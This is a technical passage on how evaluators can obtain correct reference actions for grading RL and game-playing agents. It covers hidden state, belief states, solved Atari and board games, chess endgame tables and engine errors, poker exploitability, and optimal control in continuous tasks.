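The main thing an ordinary Atari agent lacks, then, is memory. The decomposition above counts any loss due to forgetting towards the learning gap, which is reasonable when judging the whole agent, including its design. Judging only how well training worked would require a third reference, the best policy that uses four images. This policy is awkward to compute because four images are not a Markov state, so the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them.

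### Physics simulators and the clock

Less of the state is hidden in the simulated robot tasks. Hopper's body has six positions and six velocities, and the agent observes all of them except the distance travelled. This omission doesn't affect the best action, because the ground is flat and the reward depends on speed. The usual version of the task also clips velocities to ±10, so the agent cannot distinguish a velocity of 12 from one of 15.

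MuJoCo calculates contact forces by successive approximation, starting from the previous step's solution, which is an easily overlooked part of the simulator's state. Two runs with the same positions and velocities but different starting points can differ in the last decimal places, and repeated contact with the ground can magnify the difference. This will rarely change which action is best, but an evaluator who restores a state to compare two actions should restore the solver's starting point too. Otherwise, some of the measured difference may not come from the actions.

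The most important hidden variable in these tasks is often the time remaining. It can change the best action while the robot's observation stays the same, as it did for the two routes in the last section. A policy that sees only the current observation must then respond the same way early and late in the episode. If the time limit is part of the task, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) recommends giving the agent the remaining time as an input. If the limit only exists to divide training into pieces, the paper recommends that the learning algorithm estimate the value of continuing instead of treating the cut-off as a real ending.

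Reference actions must account for the time remaining if the time limit is part of the task, and ignore it otherwise. An evaluator can read the clock even when the agent cannot. A history-based oracle that knows the limit can count its steps, so here too the agent's loss comes from a lack of memory.

### Beliefs as states

When the state is uncertain, an agent can keep a probability distribution over hidden states, called a belief state, instead of its history.

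In the door problem, let $p$ be the probability that the prize is on the left. Opening the more likely door earns $\max(p, 1-p)$ on average and looking earns 0.9, so looking is best whenever $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a free hint that is right 80% of the time points left. Then $p$ is 0.8 and the agent should still look. If a second, independent hint agrees, the odds are 16 to 1, $p$ is about 0.94, and the agent should open the left door without looking. The correct action has changed even though the prize has not moved, so a list of history-based reference actions has to be indexed by beliefs or histories, not by the simulator's state alone.

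An information state is the more general idea. It is any summary of the history that is sufficient, together with the next action, to predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. Ouerdane and colleagues prove that a partially observed problem then becomes a fully observed one, with the summary $b$ in place of the state:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big\{ R(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(b')\mid b,a\big] \Big\}$$

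The difficulty is the size of $b$. With two doors it is one number, and with a finite set of hidden states it is a list of probabilities. For a general system with continuous hidden states it is a whole probability density, which no finite list of numbers can describe exactly. (The same group uses information states to construct tasks whose best history-based policy is known in advance.)

### How large the penalty is in a linear system

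The information penalty has an exact formula in a standard control engineering problem with a linear system and Gaussian noise. The next state is $x' = Ax + Ga + w$, and the agent receives the measurement $y = Cx + v$, where $w$ and $v$ are random noise. Each step has cost $x^\top Qx + a^\top Ra$, so lower is now better.

If the agent sees the state, the optimal action is $-Kx$ for a certain matrix $K$, and the optimal cost is $x^\top Px$ plus a constant. The regret of any other action $a$ is

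$$(a+Kx)^\top M\,(a+Kx), \qquad M = R + \gamma G^\top PG$$

If the agent has only the noisy measurements, a standard method called the Kalman filter gives the best estimate $\mu$ of the state, and the optimal action is $-K\mu$. Substituting this for $a$ leaves a regret that depends only on the estimation error $x-\mu$. Let $E$ be the covariance of that error, assumed to be the same at every step. The expected regret per step is then $\operatorname{tr}(K^\top MKE)$, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first section showed that an optimality gap is the discounted sum of expected regrets, so

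$$\text{information penalty} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\operatorname{tr}(K^\top MKE)$$

Ouerdane and colleagues print a different formula, $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\operatorname{tr}(PK^\top MKE)$, which appears to be a mistake. Doubling $Q$ and $R$ only changes the unit of cost, so it should double the penalty. But it doubles both $P$ and $M$ and leaves $K$ and $E$ unchanged, so the penalty in the printed formula quadruples. The additional $\gamma$ would be right if the agent knew the state exactly on the first step, but the rest of their calculation assumes the uncertainty $E$ from the start. Solving their own equations for the two optimal costs and subtracting also gives the formula without the extra factors.

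Take the simplest case, with a single state variable, all the constants and both noise variances equal to 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $E$ is about 0.62 and the penalty about 5.2. Starting from an estimate of zero, the full-state oracle has an expected cost of 15.3 and the best policy with the noisy sensor 20.5. A learner that did everything right would look 34% worse than optimal to an evaluator who used the full-state reference. (The printed formula would give a penalty of 7.4.)

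### References that use only the agent's evidence

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a reference policy of this kind for language models that manage an importer's stock over 26 weeks. The agent cannot see six things, such as whether a port is congested or a supplier is failing, but each produces noisy symptoms in a weekly report. The agent can pay $30 for a briefing on the true state of the Suez Canal. A full-state oracle would never buy this briefing because it already has the information.

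The reference policy receives the same reports as the agent. The hidden factors change independently of each other and of the agent's actions, so the belief about them splits into six small parts that a program can update exactly. Each week the program samples about 200 possible futures from this belief, tests a short list of orders and other actions on all of them, and chooses the one with the lowest average cost. A score of 1 means matching this policy, and 0 means matching a simple rule that ignores the symptoms.

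Four language models noticed 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Deb and Krishnan slightly overstate the case when they argue that, with a fair reference, a shortfall reflects poor action rather than missing knowledge. A fair reference removes the information penalty, but an agent can still draw worse conclusions from the reports than an exact calculation would give, and that loss stays in the learning gap. The stronger evidence for their claim is their separate grading of the reasons the models wrote down each week, which showed that the two lowest-scoring models identified problems slightly faster than the others.

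The reference also has two limits. It uses the true probabilities with which problems begin and end, while the models get only a verbal description. Its beliefs are exact, but it selects actions from a short list using a sample of possible futures, so it is a strong policy but not proven optimal.

A history-based oracle needs probabilities for the hidden states, which often nobody can supply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, mostly avoid needing these probabilities. They test models on single decisions, many of them in text-based simulations of housework, grid worlds and cooking. For each decision, a program builds a map from what the agent has seen and finds every shortest plan. The first actions of those plans count as correct only if the agent has already seen the objects it needs and the set of correct actions stays the same whether the unseen cells are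 free, blocked or as they really are. In every other state, any action that reveals an unseen location counts as correct.

The first rule is strict enough to be convincing, since what the agent hasn't seen cannot change the label. The second is lenient. If the agent is looking for a mug, the label accepts trying either the kitchen cupboard or the bathtub first. The cupboard is probably the better choice, but ranking the two would require probabilities.

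Li and colleagues also replayed the decisions labelled wrong in the real simulators. Depending on the model and the simulation, 5–42% of them were optimal. They take this to mean that the labels are sometimes too strict. Some of these decisions may have been lucky guesses, however, because the labels are based on the agent's history, while a search in the real simulator uses the full state, including facts the agent had not seen.

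### What the hardness results rule out

Computing history-based reference actions can be extremely hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether some policy can reach a given expected return in a partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe they have no efficient solution, although the fully observed version of this problem does. Madani, Hanks and Condon later showed that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every such problem, whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

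Both results apply to methods that must work for every problem of a given type, so they don't show that any particular benchmark is hard. The door problem takes one line of arithmetic. In the stock problem, a program can track beliefs exactly because the designers made the six factors independent. A deterministic Atari game with a fixed start has no uncertainty to track, although finding the best sequence of actions may still be infeasible.

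Discounting also helps. If rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the return. An algorithm can therefore leave out those later steps and still be accurate enough for most evaluators, though it may take impractically long to run.

An evaluator can sometimes do without the history-based optimum, because it can't be higher than the full-state optimum or lower than the return of any known history-based policy. If the full-state oracle earns 1 and an agent earns 0.9, the agent's learning gap is at most 0.1. This limits how much return the agent can have lost through its mistakes in total, but it doesn't provide the correct action for every situation.

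## Finding correct moves in games

The most reliable way to find the correct action for every situation is backward induction, which works through the whole game from the end. At the last step, the best action is the one with the largest reward, and that reward is the value of the state. Those values are then used to compare the actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

Suppose an agent chooses left or right, then up or down, and receives a single reward at the end:

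| First move | Then up | Then down |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 3 |
| Right | 6 | 0 |

The best second move is up in both cases, with a value of 4 after going left and 6 after going right. The correct first move is therefore right, and going left has a regret of 2. The calculation also gives the best move after going left, which an evaluator needs when grading an agent that makes mistakes.

Now suppose an opponent makes the second move and wants the agent's reward to be as small as possible. Each first move is then worth the smaller number in its row, 3 for left and 0 for right, so left is correct. This version of backward induction, which takes the maximum on the agent's turns and the minimum on the opponent's, is called minimax. It suits games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

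### Short Atari games, solved exactly

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, applied backward induction to parts of standard benchmarks. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic tasks, each with a complete table that lists every reachable state and the reward and next state for each action. Atari games supply 67 of the tasks, Procgen 55, and MiniGrid 33. Procgen is a collection of computer-generated game levels that includes CoinRun, and MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds.

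To build a table, a program keeps a list of states with untried actions. At first, the list contains only the starting state. The program restores a state from the list, tries an untried action, and records the reward and the next state. If the next state is new, the program adds it to the list. When no untried actions remain, the program merges states that have the same screen, rewards and successors, because they differ only in irrelevant internal data.

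Merging identical states and storing each one once greatly reduces the work. With 18 joystick actions, there are about 3.6 trillion ways to play 10 steps, but in Alien they lead to only about 800,000 distinct states. Even so, a saved Atari state takes up 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million of them would fill more than a terabyte, and the researchers had to compress them. The largest tables took around five days to build and analyse.

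To keep the tables to a manageable size, Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the games considerably:

- Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers dropped any version of a game with more than 100 million states, so some Atari games are missing altogether and others appear several times with different lengths.
- In most Atari games, the agent makes only two decisions a second, so 10 steps cover five seconds of play and 200 steps cover 100 seconds.
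- Every episode begins in the same state and ends when the agent loses a life.
- Rewards are rescaled but not clipped, since clipping can change which policy is optimal.

In Montezuma's Revenge, no sequence of 10 steps earned a reward and 20 steps produced too many states, so the researchers settled on 15.

The tables give the best possible return, so researchers can check whether a learning algorithm has reached it. PPO, a widely used algorithm, reached the optimum within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 tasks, and DQN did so in 117. Neither algorithm reached it within that limit in 36 tasks.

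The most surprising finding concerns random play. For each action, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the expected return if the agent takes that action and then acts at random until the end. In 104 tasks, about two-thirds, always choosing the action with the highest such value is an optimal policy. The tasks divide as follows:

| | PPO found the optimum | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by random-play values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
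| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

The left-or-right game shows how this can fail. With random second moves, left averages 3.5 and right averages 3, so the rule picks left, although right leads to the best reward. If the 0 in the table were a 2, right would average 4 and the rule would work. Random play is a good guide when a strong first move stays strong if the agent plays randomly afterwards.

This suggests a way to estimate reference actions in an emulator with less compute. After trying each action, the evaluator can play on at random many times instead of playing as well as possible. However, "optimal" here means that the policy gets the best return from the start of the episode. Such a policy can still choose badly in states it never visits, including states a weaker agent reaches by making mistakes.

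The results also don't carry over easily to full-length games. An Atari game with the usual settings can last 27,000 decisions, and Laidlaw and colleagues call a complete table for it intractable. Judging by their figures, random play may become a worse guide as episodes get longer. When it isn't good enough, one can search every sequence of the next few actions and use random play only to evaluate what follows. In Breakout, looking one step ahead is enough in a 20-step episode, but a 70-step episode requires 40 steps of exhaustive search and a 200-step episode requires 105. The trend isn't uniform, since Freeway needs 39 steps in a 100-step episode but only 3 in a 200-step one.

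An algorithm based on random-play values outscored both PPO and DQN in two of seven full-length Atari games, and outscored one of them in three more. So random-play values remain useful for earning points in full-length games, but nobody knows how far any of the three algorithms was from the best possible score.

Cutting a game short, like any time limit, can also change which action is correct. Laidlaw and colleagues corrected for this in Skiing by letting the game run for another 200 frames after the agent's last decision, so that the rewards would reflect those of a longer game.

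BRIDGE supplies correct actions for parts of real Atari games, which is good evidence against the strong form of Gavenski and Rodrigues's complaint. A whole game has too many states for anyone to do the same.

### Solved games and endgame tables

Board games can have far more states than a short piece of an Atari game, but researchers have solved several of them completely or in part. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the opening position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result from the opening. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

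Grading an agent generally requires a strong solution, which gives a correct move for every legal position. A weak solution can omit positions that its own strategy avoids, and an agent that makes mistakes will soon reach such positions.

Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, has been strongly solved. With perfect play, the first player wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a program that built an 89.6-gigabyte table of wins, draws and losses in 47 hours on one processor core. The table uses roughly a sixth of a bit for each of the game's approximately 4.5 trillion positions, because it stores patterns shared by many positions only once.

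A solver can also calculate answers on demand. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) evaluates agents that learned Connect Four through self-play, using a free solver by Pascal Pons that gives both the result and the number of moves needed to reach it. By contrast, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports how often language models choose an optimal move in tic-tac-toe and Nim, but gives only win rates and game lengths for Connect Four, on the grounds that its game tree is too large to compute exact optimality easily. Solvers such as Pons's can do this computation, though it is less convenient than for the smaller games.

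Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa claims to have weakly solved Othello, also as a draw. His program chose 2,587 early positions whose results would together prove the draw. It then broke them down into about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and solved each one. The claim comes from a single-author preprint, and Takizawa concedes that he cannot entirely rule out hardware errors, although most calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory. He published the code and raw results, so others can check them.

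Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't provide a complete set of correct moves for Othello. Takizawa's program never loses, but he does not guarantee that it exploits an opponent's blunder. He proposes the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always makes the best move, even after a blunder by the opponent. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) develops this idea with experiments on Connect Four and a smaller Othello board.

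No one has solved chess from the opening position, but endgame tables solve it when few pieces remain. Positions can repeat, so there is no fixed last step to work backwards from, and the program starts with every possible checkmate instead. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the positions left unmarked are draws.

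Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set, which anyone can consult on the chess site Lichess.

### When several moves win

A chess player with a king and queen against a lone king often has many winning moves. If a win counts as 1 regardless of how long it takes, all of these moves are optimal. In a lost position, every legal move is optimal in this sense. The Nim games in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* begin with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, a lost position for the first player, so every opening move is optimal if only the result counts.

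Many tables and solvers also record the distance to mate, the number of moves to checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. If reference actions are chosen by this distance, only the fastest wins and the slowest losses count as correct. A discount factor has a similar effect. Whether to use the distance depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent gave up a winning position should accept every winning move, while one who wants to measure efficiency should use the distance.

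In chess, the fifty-move rule can change which move is correct. It lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Some theoretically won positions take longer than that to win, so they are draws under tournament rules. If the count has reached 45, the shortest route to mate may be too slow, and the correct move may be a pawn move that delays mate but resets the count. For this reason, the Syzygy tables record the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to mate.

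A player can also move the queen back and forth, keeping a winning position each time, until the opponent claims a draw. A table that ignores the rule would give all these moves a regret of zero, even though the player has lost half a point. These regrets don't sum to the optimality gap, as the earlier result requires, because the table leaves the move count out of the state. With the count included, one of the queen moves is the mistake that makes the win impossible.

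This may not matter much in practice. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which uses tables to grade human players, treats the effect of such drawing rules as negligible for its purposes. A program whose objective doesn't favor faster wins may be more likely to trigger them.

### Strong engines as substitutes

For most of a chess game there is no table, so evaluators usually compare moves with those of an engine, a program that plays chess. The strongest engines, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, play far better than any human, but not perfectly. Haque, Wei and Müller point out in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022) that programs like Leela get varying results when they play against themselves. Two perfect players would get the same result every time, so some of the programs' moves must be mistakes.

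Endgame tables make it possible to measure how often this happens. Leela has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that looks ahead from them. Haque and colleagues tested it on three- and four-piece endings, using positions in which the wrong move would change the result. They counted any move that preserved the result as correct. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, with 20.6 million positions, gives these error rates:

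| Network | Network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The lowest rate corresponds to 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. The trained network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings when it used the search.

The errors were concentrated in certain positions, such as drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where the trained network without search was wrong about 2% of the time. More search usually helped, though sometimes only after many simulations. In one position, the network without search chose the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a move that only drew, and Leela switched back to the winning move after about 2,700 simulations.

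*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared later versions of both engines on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish's network chose a wrong move in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some mistakes would surprise a human player. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of the Stockfish network's mistakes came when it could have captured the pawn. Letting the engines search 400 positions before choosing a move greatly reduced both engines' errors in the four sets of endings where the researchers tried it.

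These rates describe the simplest positions in chess. Nobody can measure the rate in the middle game. It may well be higher there, but evaluators normally let an engine search far more than 400 positions. More search doesn't guarantee a correct move in unusual positions. In a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, and it rated the chance of winning with its preferred move at 5.9%.

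Consistency checks can catch some errors without a table. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, which casts doubt on a reference action based on them. Both could still be wrong if they agree, so passing the test doesn't prove a reference action correct.

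### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs stronger than any human can have serious blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs defeat it easily (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025).

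In the main attack, called "cyclic", KataGo ends up with a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts have learned to beat the program the same way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. The new version beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. (It needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.) Another attacker tricked a slightly older version into giving away two stones, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions.
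- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it, at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design. Cyclic attacks beat that as well.

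An evaluator who used KataGo's moves as reference actions in these games would mark some game-losing blunders as correct. The positions rarely occur in ordinary play, so an engine can be strong on average and still misjudge them. An agent that is still learning, or that plays strangely, may often reach unusual positions, so it is sensible to search much more deeply when the engine's label looks odd and compare the result with an unrelated engine's. This isn't a complete safeguard, since the original attack also worked against other Go programs without modification.

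### Grading language models' moves

Several recent benchmarks use engines to grade the chess moves of language models. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play against an opponent that moves at random, and checked each move with Stockfish. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, chose Stockfish's preferred move 19.5% of the time and blundered on 4.2% of its moves. GPT-4.1-mini chose the preferred move 4.1% of the time and blundered on 31.3% of its moves. The blunder rate is more informative than the best-move rate, which doesn't count other moves that win just as surely.

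*ChessArena* (2025) uses a looser standard and counts the three moves that Stockfish rates highest as "top moves". This includes two losing moves when only one move avoids defeat, and leaves out seven winning moves when there are ten. The number of optimal moves varies by position, so a better rule would accept every move whose rating is within some margin of the best.

Any margin produces borderline cases, and two benchmarks leave these out. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tests whether a model's commentary on a chess game praises good moves and criticises bad ones. It excludes 60 of its 325 positions because the move played was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. *ChessQA* (2025) tests whether models can judge how strong a position is, with answers taken from stored engine analyses. It uses only positions whose scores fall within five ranges with gaps between them, so a small engine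 error is unlikely to change the answer. Excluding borderline cases makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the close decisions, where strong players are most likely to differ.

Other benchmarks do not grade moves. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by their results against each other in ten games. These include Connect Four, where an exact solver could grade every move, and two-player no-limit poker, which has no known exact solution.

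### Opponents

Tables and engines score each move as if the opponent will make the best reply. In the left-or-right game, left was correct because the opponent would reply to right with the move worth 0. If the opponent instead makes the wrong reply with probability $p$, left is worth $3+p$ and right is worth $6p$, so right is better when $p$ is above 0.6. A reference action in a two-player game therefore depends on the opponent as well as the position.

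The models in *LLM CHESS* played against an opponent that moved at random, but Stockfish graded their moves as if they faced a strong player. Some of the moves it labeled blunders probably did them no harm. The grades are still a useful measure of chess ability, but they don't show which moves would have been best for winning those games.

The opponent also matters when perfect play ends in a draw. In the board game Nine Men's Morris, a player may have many moves that keep the draw, and a strong solution treats them as equal. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) ranks the draws by how promising they are against an imperfect opponent. Its program steers towards positions where the opponent has difficulty finding the moves that keep the draw. In the standard game, once the program had a path to one such group of endings, its opponent almost always made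 a mistake before reaching them and lost.

### Hidden cards and random choices

In some games, a player must be unpredictable. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Against an opponent who plays this way, rock, paper and scissors all average 0 points, so no single choice can be a mistake.

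In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock is playing badly, since an opponent who notices can play paper and win every time. Exploitability measures this weakness as the amount a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy, compared with what it gains against equilibrium play. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 point per game. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each loses to paper half the time and beats it a quarter of the time, so the exploitability is 0.25. The fault is in how often the player chooses each move, so an evaluator needs the policy's probabilities or a long record of its choices to find it.

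In poker, where cards are hidden, the correct move can depend on the opponent's strategy. Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot and the opponent bets another. The agent can fold, or pay 1 chip to call and win the 2 chips if the opponent is bluffing. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 1 the rest of the time, so it averages 0, the same as folding. In equilibrium, the opponent bluffs at this rate, and the agent calls half the time so that bluffs also average 0. Neither a call nor a fold is then wrong. Against an opponent who never bluffs, however, calling is wrong because it always loses a chip.

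The agent's belief about the hidden cards depends on the opponent's strategy as well as on the deal, so an evaluator cannot determine the correct action from the cards alone. Some actions are still wrong whatever the opponent's strategy, such as folding a hand that cannot lose.

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues published a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated its exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards. An opponent who knew the strategy exactly and always made the best reply would gain about one big blind every thousand hands. They called the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish their strategy statistically from a perfect one.

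Calculating a strategy's exploitability exactly requires finding the best reply to it throughout the whole game, which takes too much computation for larger games such as no-limit hold'em. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat a fixed strategy, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

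A strategy with low exploitability can still be a poor reference for some decisions. Exploitability measures the whole strategy, so a situation that arises once in a billion hands barely affects it. The strategy's action probabilities there could be badly wrong, and an agent that plays differently may reach such situations much more often.

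## Finding correct actions in physical control tasks

In chess and Atari, an agent chooses from a finite list of moves, so a program can try each one. A robot's motors accept any value within a range, and its joints can take infinitely many positions, so no program can list all the robot's possible actions or states. Complete tables like those in the last section are therefore impossible, but some continuous tasks still have exact correct actions.

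### A continuous task with an exact answer

Suppose a cart is at position $s$ on a line. At each step the agent moves it by any distance $a$, so that $s' = s + a$. The cost of each step is $s^2 + a^2$, which penalizes both being away from zero and moving. There is no discount and no time limit, and $V^*(s)$ now stands for the lowest possible total cost.

Try a solution of the form $V^*(s) = Ps^2$, where $P$ is an unknown number. The Bellman equation becomes

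$$Ps^2 = \min_a\big[s^2 + a^2 + P(s+a)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = -\frac{P}{1+P}s$. Substituting this back gives $P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}$, or $P^2 = P + 1$, whose positive solution is 1.618. So

$$a^* = -0.618\,s, \qquad V^*(s) = 1.618\,s^2, \qquad \text{regret of } a = 2.618\,(a-a^*)^2$$

From $s = 10$, the correct action is −6.18 and the lowest total cost is 161.8. Moving straight to zero incurs a cost of 100 for the position and 100 for the move, so its regret is 38.2, which matches the formula. Standing still for one step has a regret of 100. Missing the correct action by 0.1 has a regret of only 0.026, so an answer key for a continuous task should allow some tolerance. In this task, the formula gives the regret for each deviation.

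Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic problem, because the next state is a linear function and the cost is quadratic. It is a simple case of the linear system used earlier to calculate an information penalty. Standard software can compute the matrix $P$ quickly even with many state variables. Ibrahim and colleagues show that in the discounted version, random pushes in the form of Gaussian noise add the same constant to the cost of every state and leave the correct action unchanged. The DeepMind Control Suite contains a task of this type, a chain of connected masses, together with a program that computes its optimal policy. The suite's standard benchmarking set omits the task because its actions and rewards have no limits.

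Limits on the action make the problem harder. If the cart can move by at most 1 per step, the agent should move at full speed until $s$ is below 1.618 and then use the formula. $V^*$ becomes piecewise quadratic, with another piece for each additional step at full speed. With several motors, capping the formula's answer at the limits may no longer give the best action.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and the cost of a grid

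Physics runs in continuous time. Suppose the state changes at the rate $f(s,a)$ and the agent pays costs at the rate $c(s,a)$. With no discount and no noise, the Bellman equation turns into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

$$0 = \min_a\big[c(s,a) + \nabla V^*(s)\cdot f(s,a)\big]$$

The slope $\nabla V^*(s)$ shows how the remaining cost changes with the state, so the second term is the rate at which that cost changes as the system moves. The cost incurred at each moment equals the reduction in the remaining cost if the agent takes the best action, and exceeds it if the agent takes a worse one. Given $V^*$, the correct action is therefore the one that minimises the expression in brackets.

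If the agent sets the cart's velocity, the solution is $V^*(s) = s^2$ and $a^* = -s$. Nobody has such a formula for a walking robot, so a computer has to approximate the solution, which is a function with one input for each state variable.

The direct way to find correct actions is to compute values on a grid of states. A program stores a value at each grid point, simulates every action from that point, and updates the value using the best result. When the next state falls between grid points, the program interpolates between their values. It repeats these updates across the whole grid until the values settle.

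This works well for a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed. With 1,000 levels of each and 100 levels of torque, one sweep takes 100 million simulated steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second. HalfCheetah has the $10^{17}$ cells counted in the first section, even with only ten levels for each observed quantity, which is very coarse for a joint angle. Storing one four-byte value per cell would take 400 petabytes. Trying ten levels for each of the six motors means a million actions per cell, so a single sweep would take about three million years at the same speed.

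If the values stored in a grid solution are within $\delta$ of $V^*$ everywhere, an action chosen by looking one step ahead has a regret of at most $2\gamma\delta$. When this bound is small, a grader can accept the action as nearly optimal without knowing the exact optimum.

Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that, for a broad class of problems, no method can avoid exponential growth in computation as dimensions are added. With $n$ state dimensions, $m$ action dimensions and a fixed discount, the number of function evaluations needed to find $V^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ grows in the worst case like $(1/\varepsilon)^{2n+m}$. For a problem of Hopper's size, with 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions, halving the error would multiply that number by about 34 million.

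The theorem assumes that transitions are random, that costs and transition probabilities change only gradually from one state or action to the next, and that an algorithm can learn about the problem only by evaluating these functions at points it chooses. The MuJoCo tasks don't fit these assumptions. Their deterministic physics should make correct actions easier to find, but the abrupt changes in contact forces do not. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so special cases such as the linear-quadratic one can still be easy. Finally, it concerns finding $V^*$ in every state, while a grader needs correct actions only in the states an agent reaches.

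### Contacts, switches and time steps

When Hopper's foot is slightly above the ground, the ground exerts no force on it, and a small change in torque leaves that force at zero. A slightly larger change may bring the foot down one step earlier and alter the whole landing, so a grid needs very small cells around such events. Methods that improve an action by following the slope of the return can also go wrong, because the slope just before contact doesn't reflect what happens after it.

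The correct action can change abruptly. Suppose a block is at rest on a frictionless track, 1 metre from a target, and must stop there as quickly as possible. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The best plan is to accelerate fully for one second, then brake fully for one second, so the correct action jumps from +1 to −1 at the halfway point. Ouerdane and colleagues list the usual causes of such switches and of the kinks in $V^*$ that often accompany them: no penalty on effort, minimising time, limits on states or actions, and physics that changes between modes.

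Near a switch, the distance from the correct action is a poor measure of error. An agent that starts braking a hundredth of a second late briefly takes an action as far from the reference action as possible, but loses very little.

Ties between optimal actions are a related problem. A motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly must swing it back and forth. When the pendulum hangs straight down, swinging left first and swinging right first are equally good, so the optimal action set contains both. Averaging them gives zero torque, which leaves the pendulum hanging. $V^*$ typically has a kink at such a point, so it has no slope there, and the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation requires a more general definition of a solution.

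The simulator's time step also affects the answer. Here is the cart again, with the agent choosing a velocity that it must keep for the whole step:

| Length of step | Correct velocity at $s = 1$ | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.618 | 1.618 |
| 0.1 | −0.951 | 1.051 |
| 0.01 | −0.995 | 1.005 |
| continuous time | −1 | 1 |

An evaluator who took the continuous-time answer as the reference for an agent with steps of length 1 would recommend an action with a regret of 0.38. To avoid this mismatch, Ouerdane and colleagues define the task and its reference policy in the same discrete time steps as the agent when they compare algorithms. (They also avoid solving for $V^*$, by choosing it first and constructing a task to fit.)

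Shorter steps also reduce the regret from a single mistake. Missing the correct velocity by 0.1 gives a regret of 0.026 with a step of 1, but only 0.0001 with a step of 0.01. The threshold for calling an action wrong should therefore depend on how often the agent acts.

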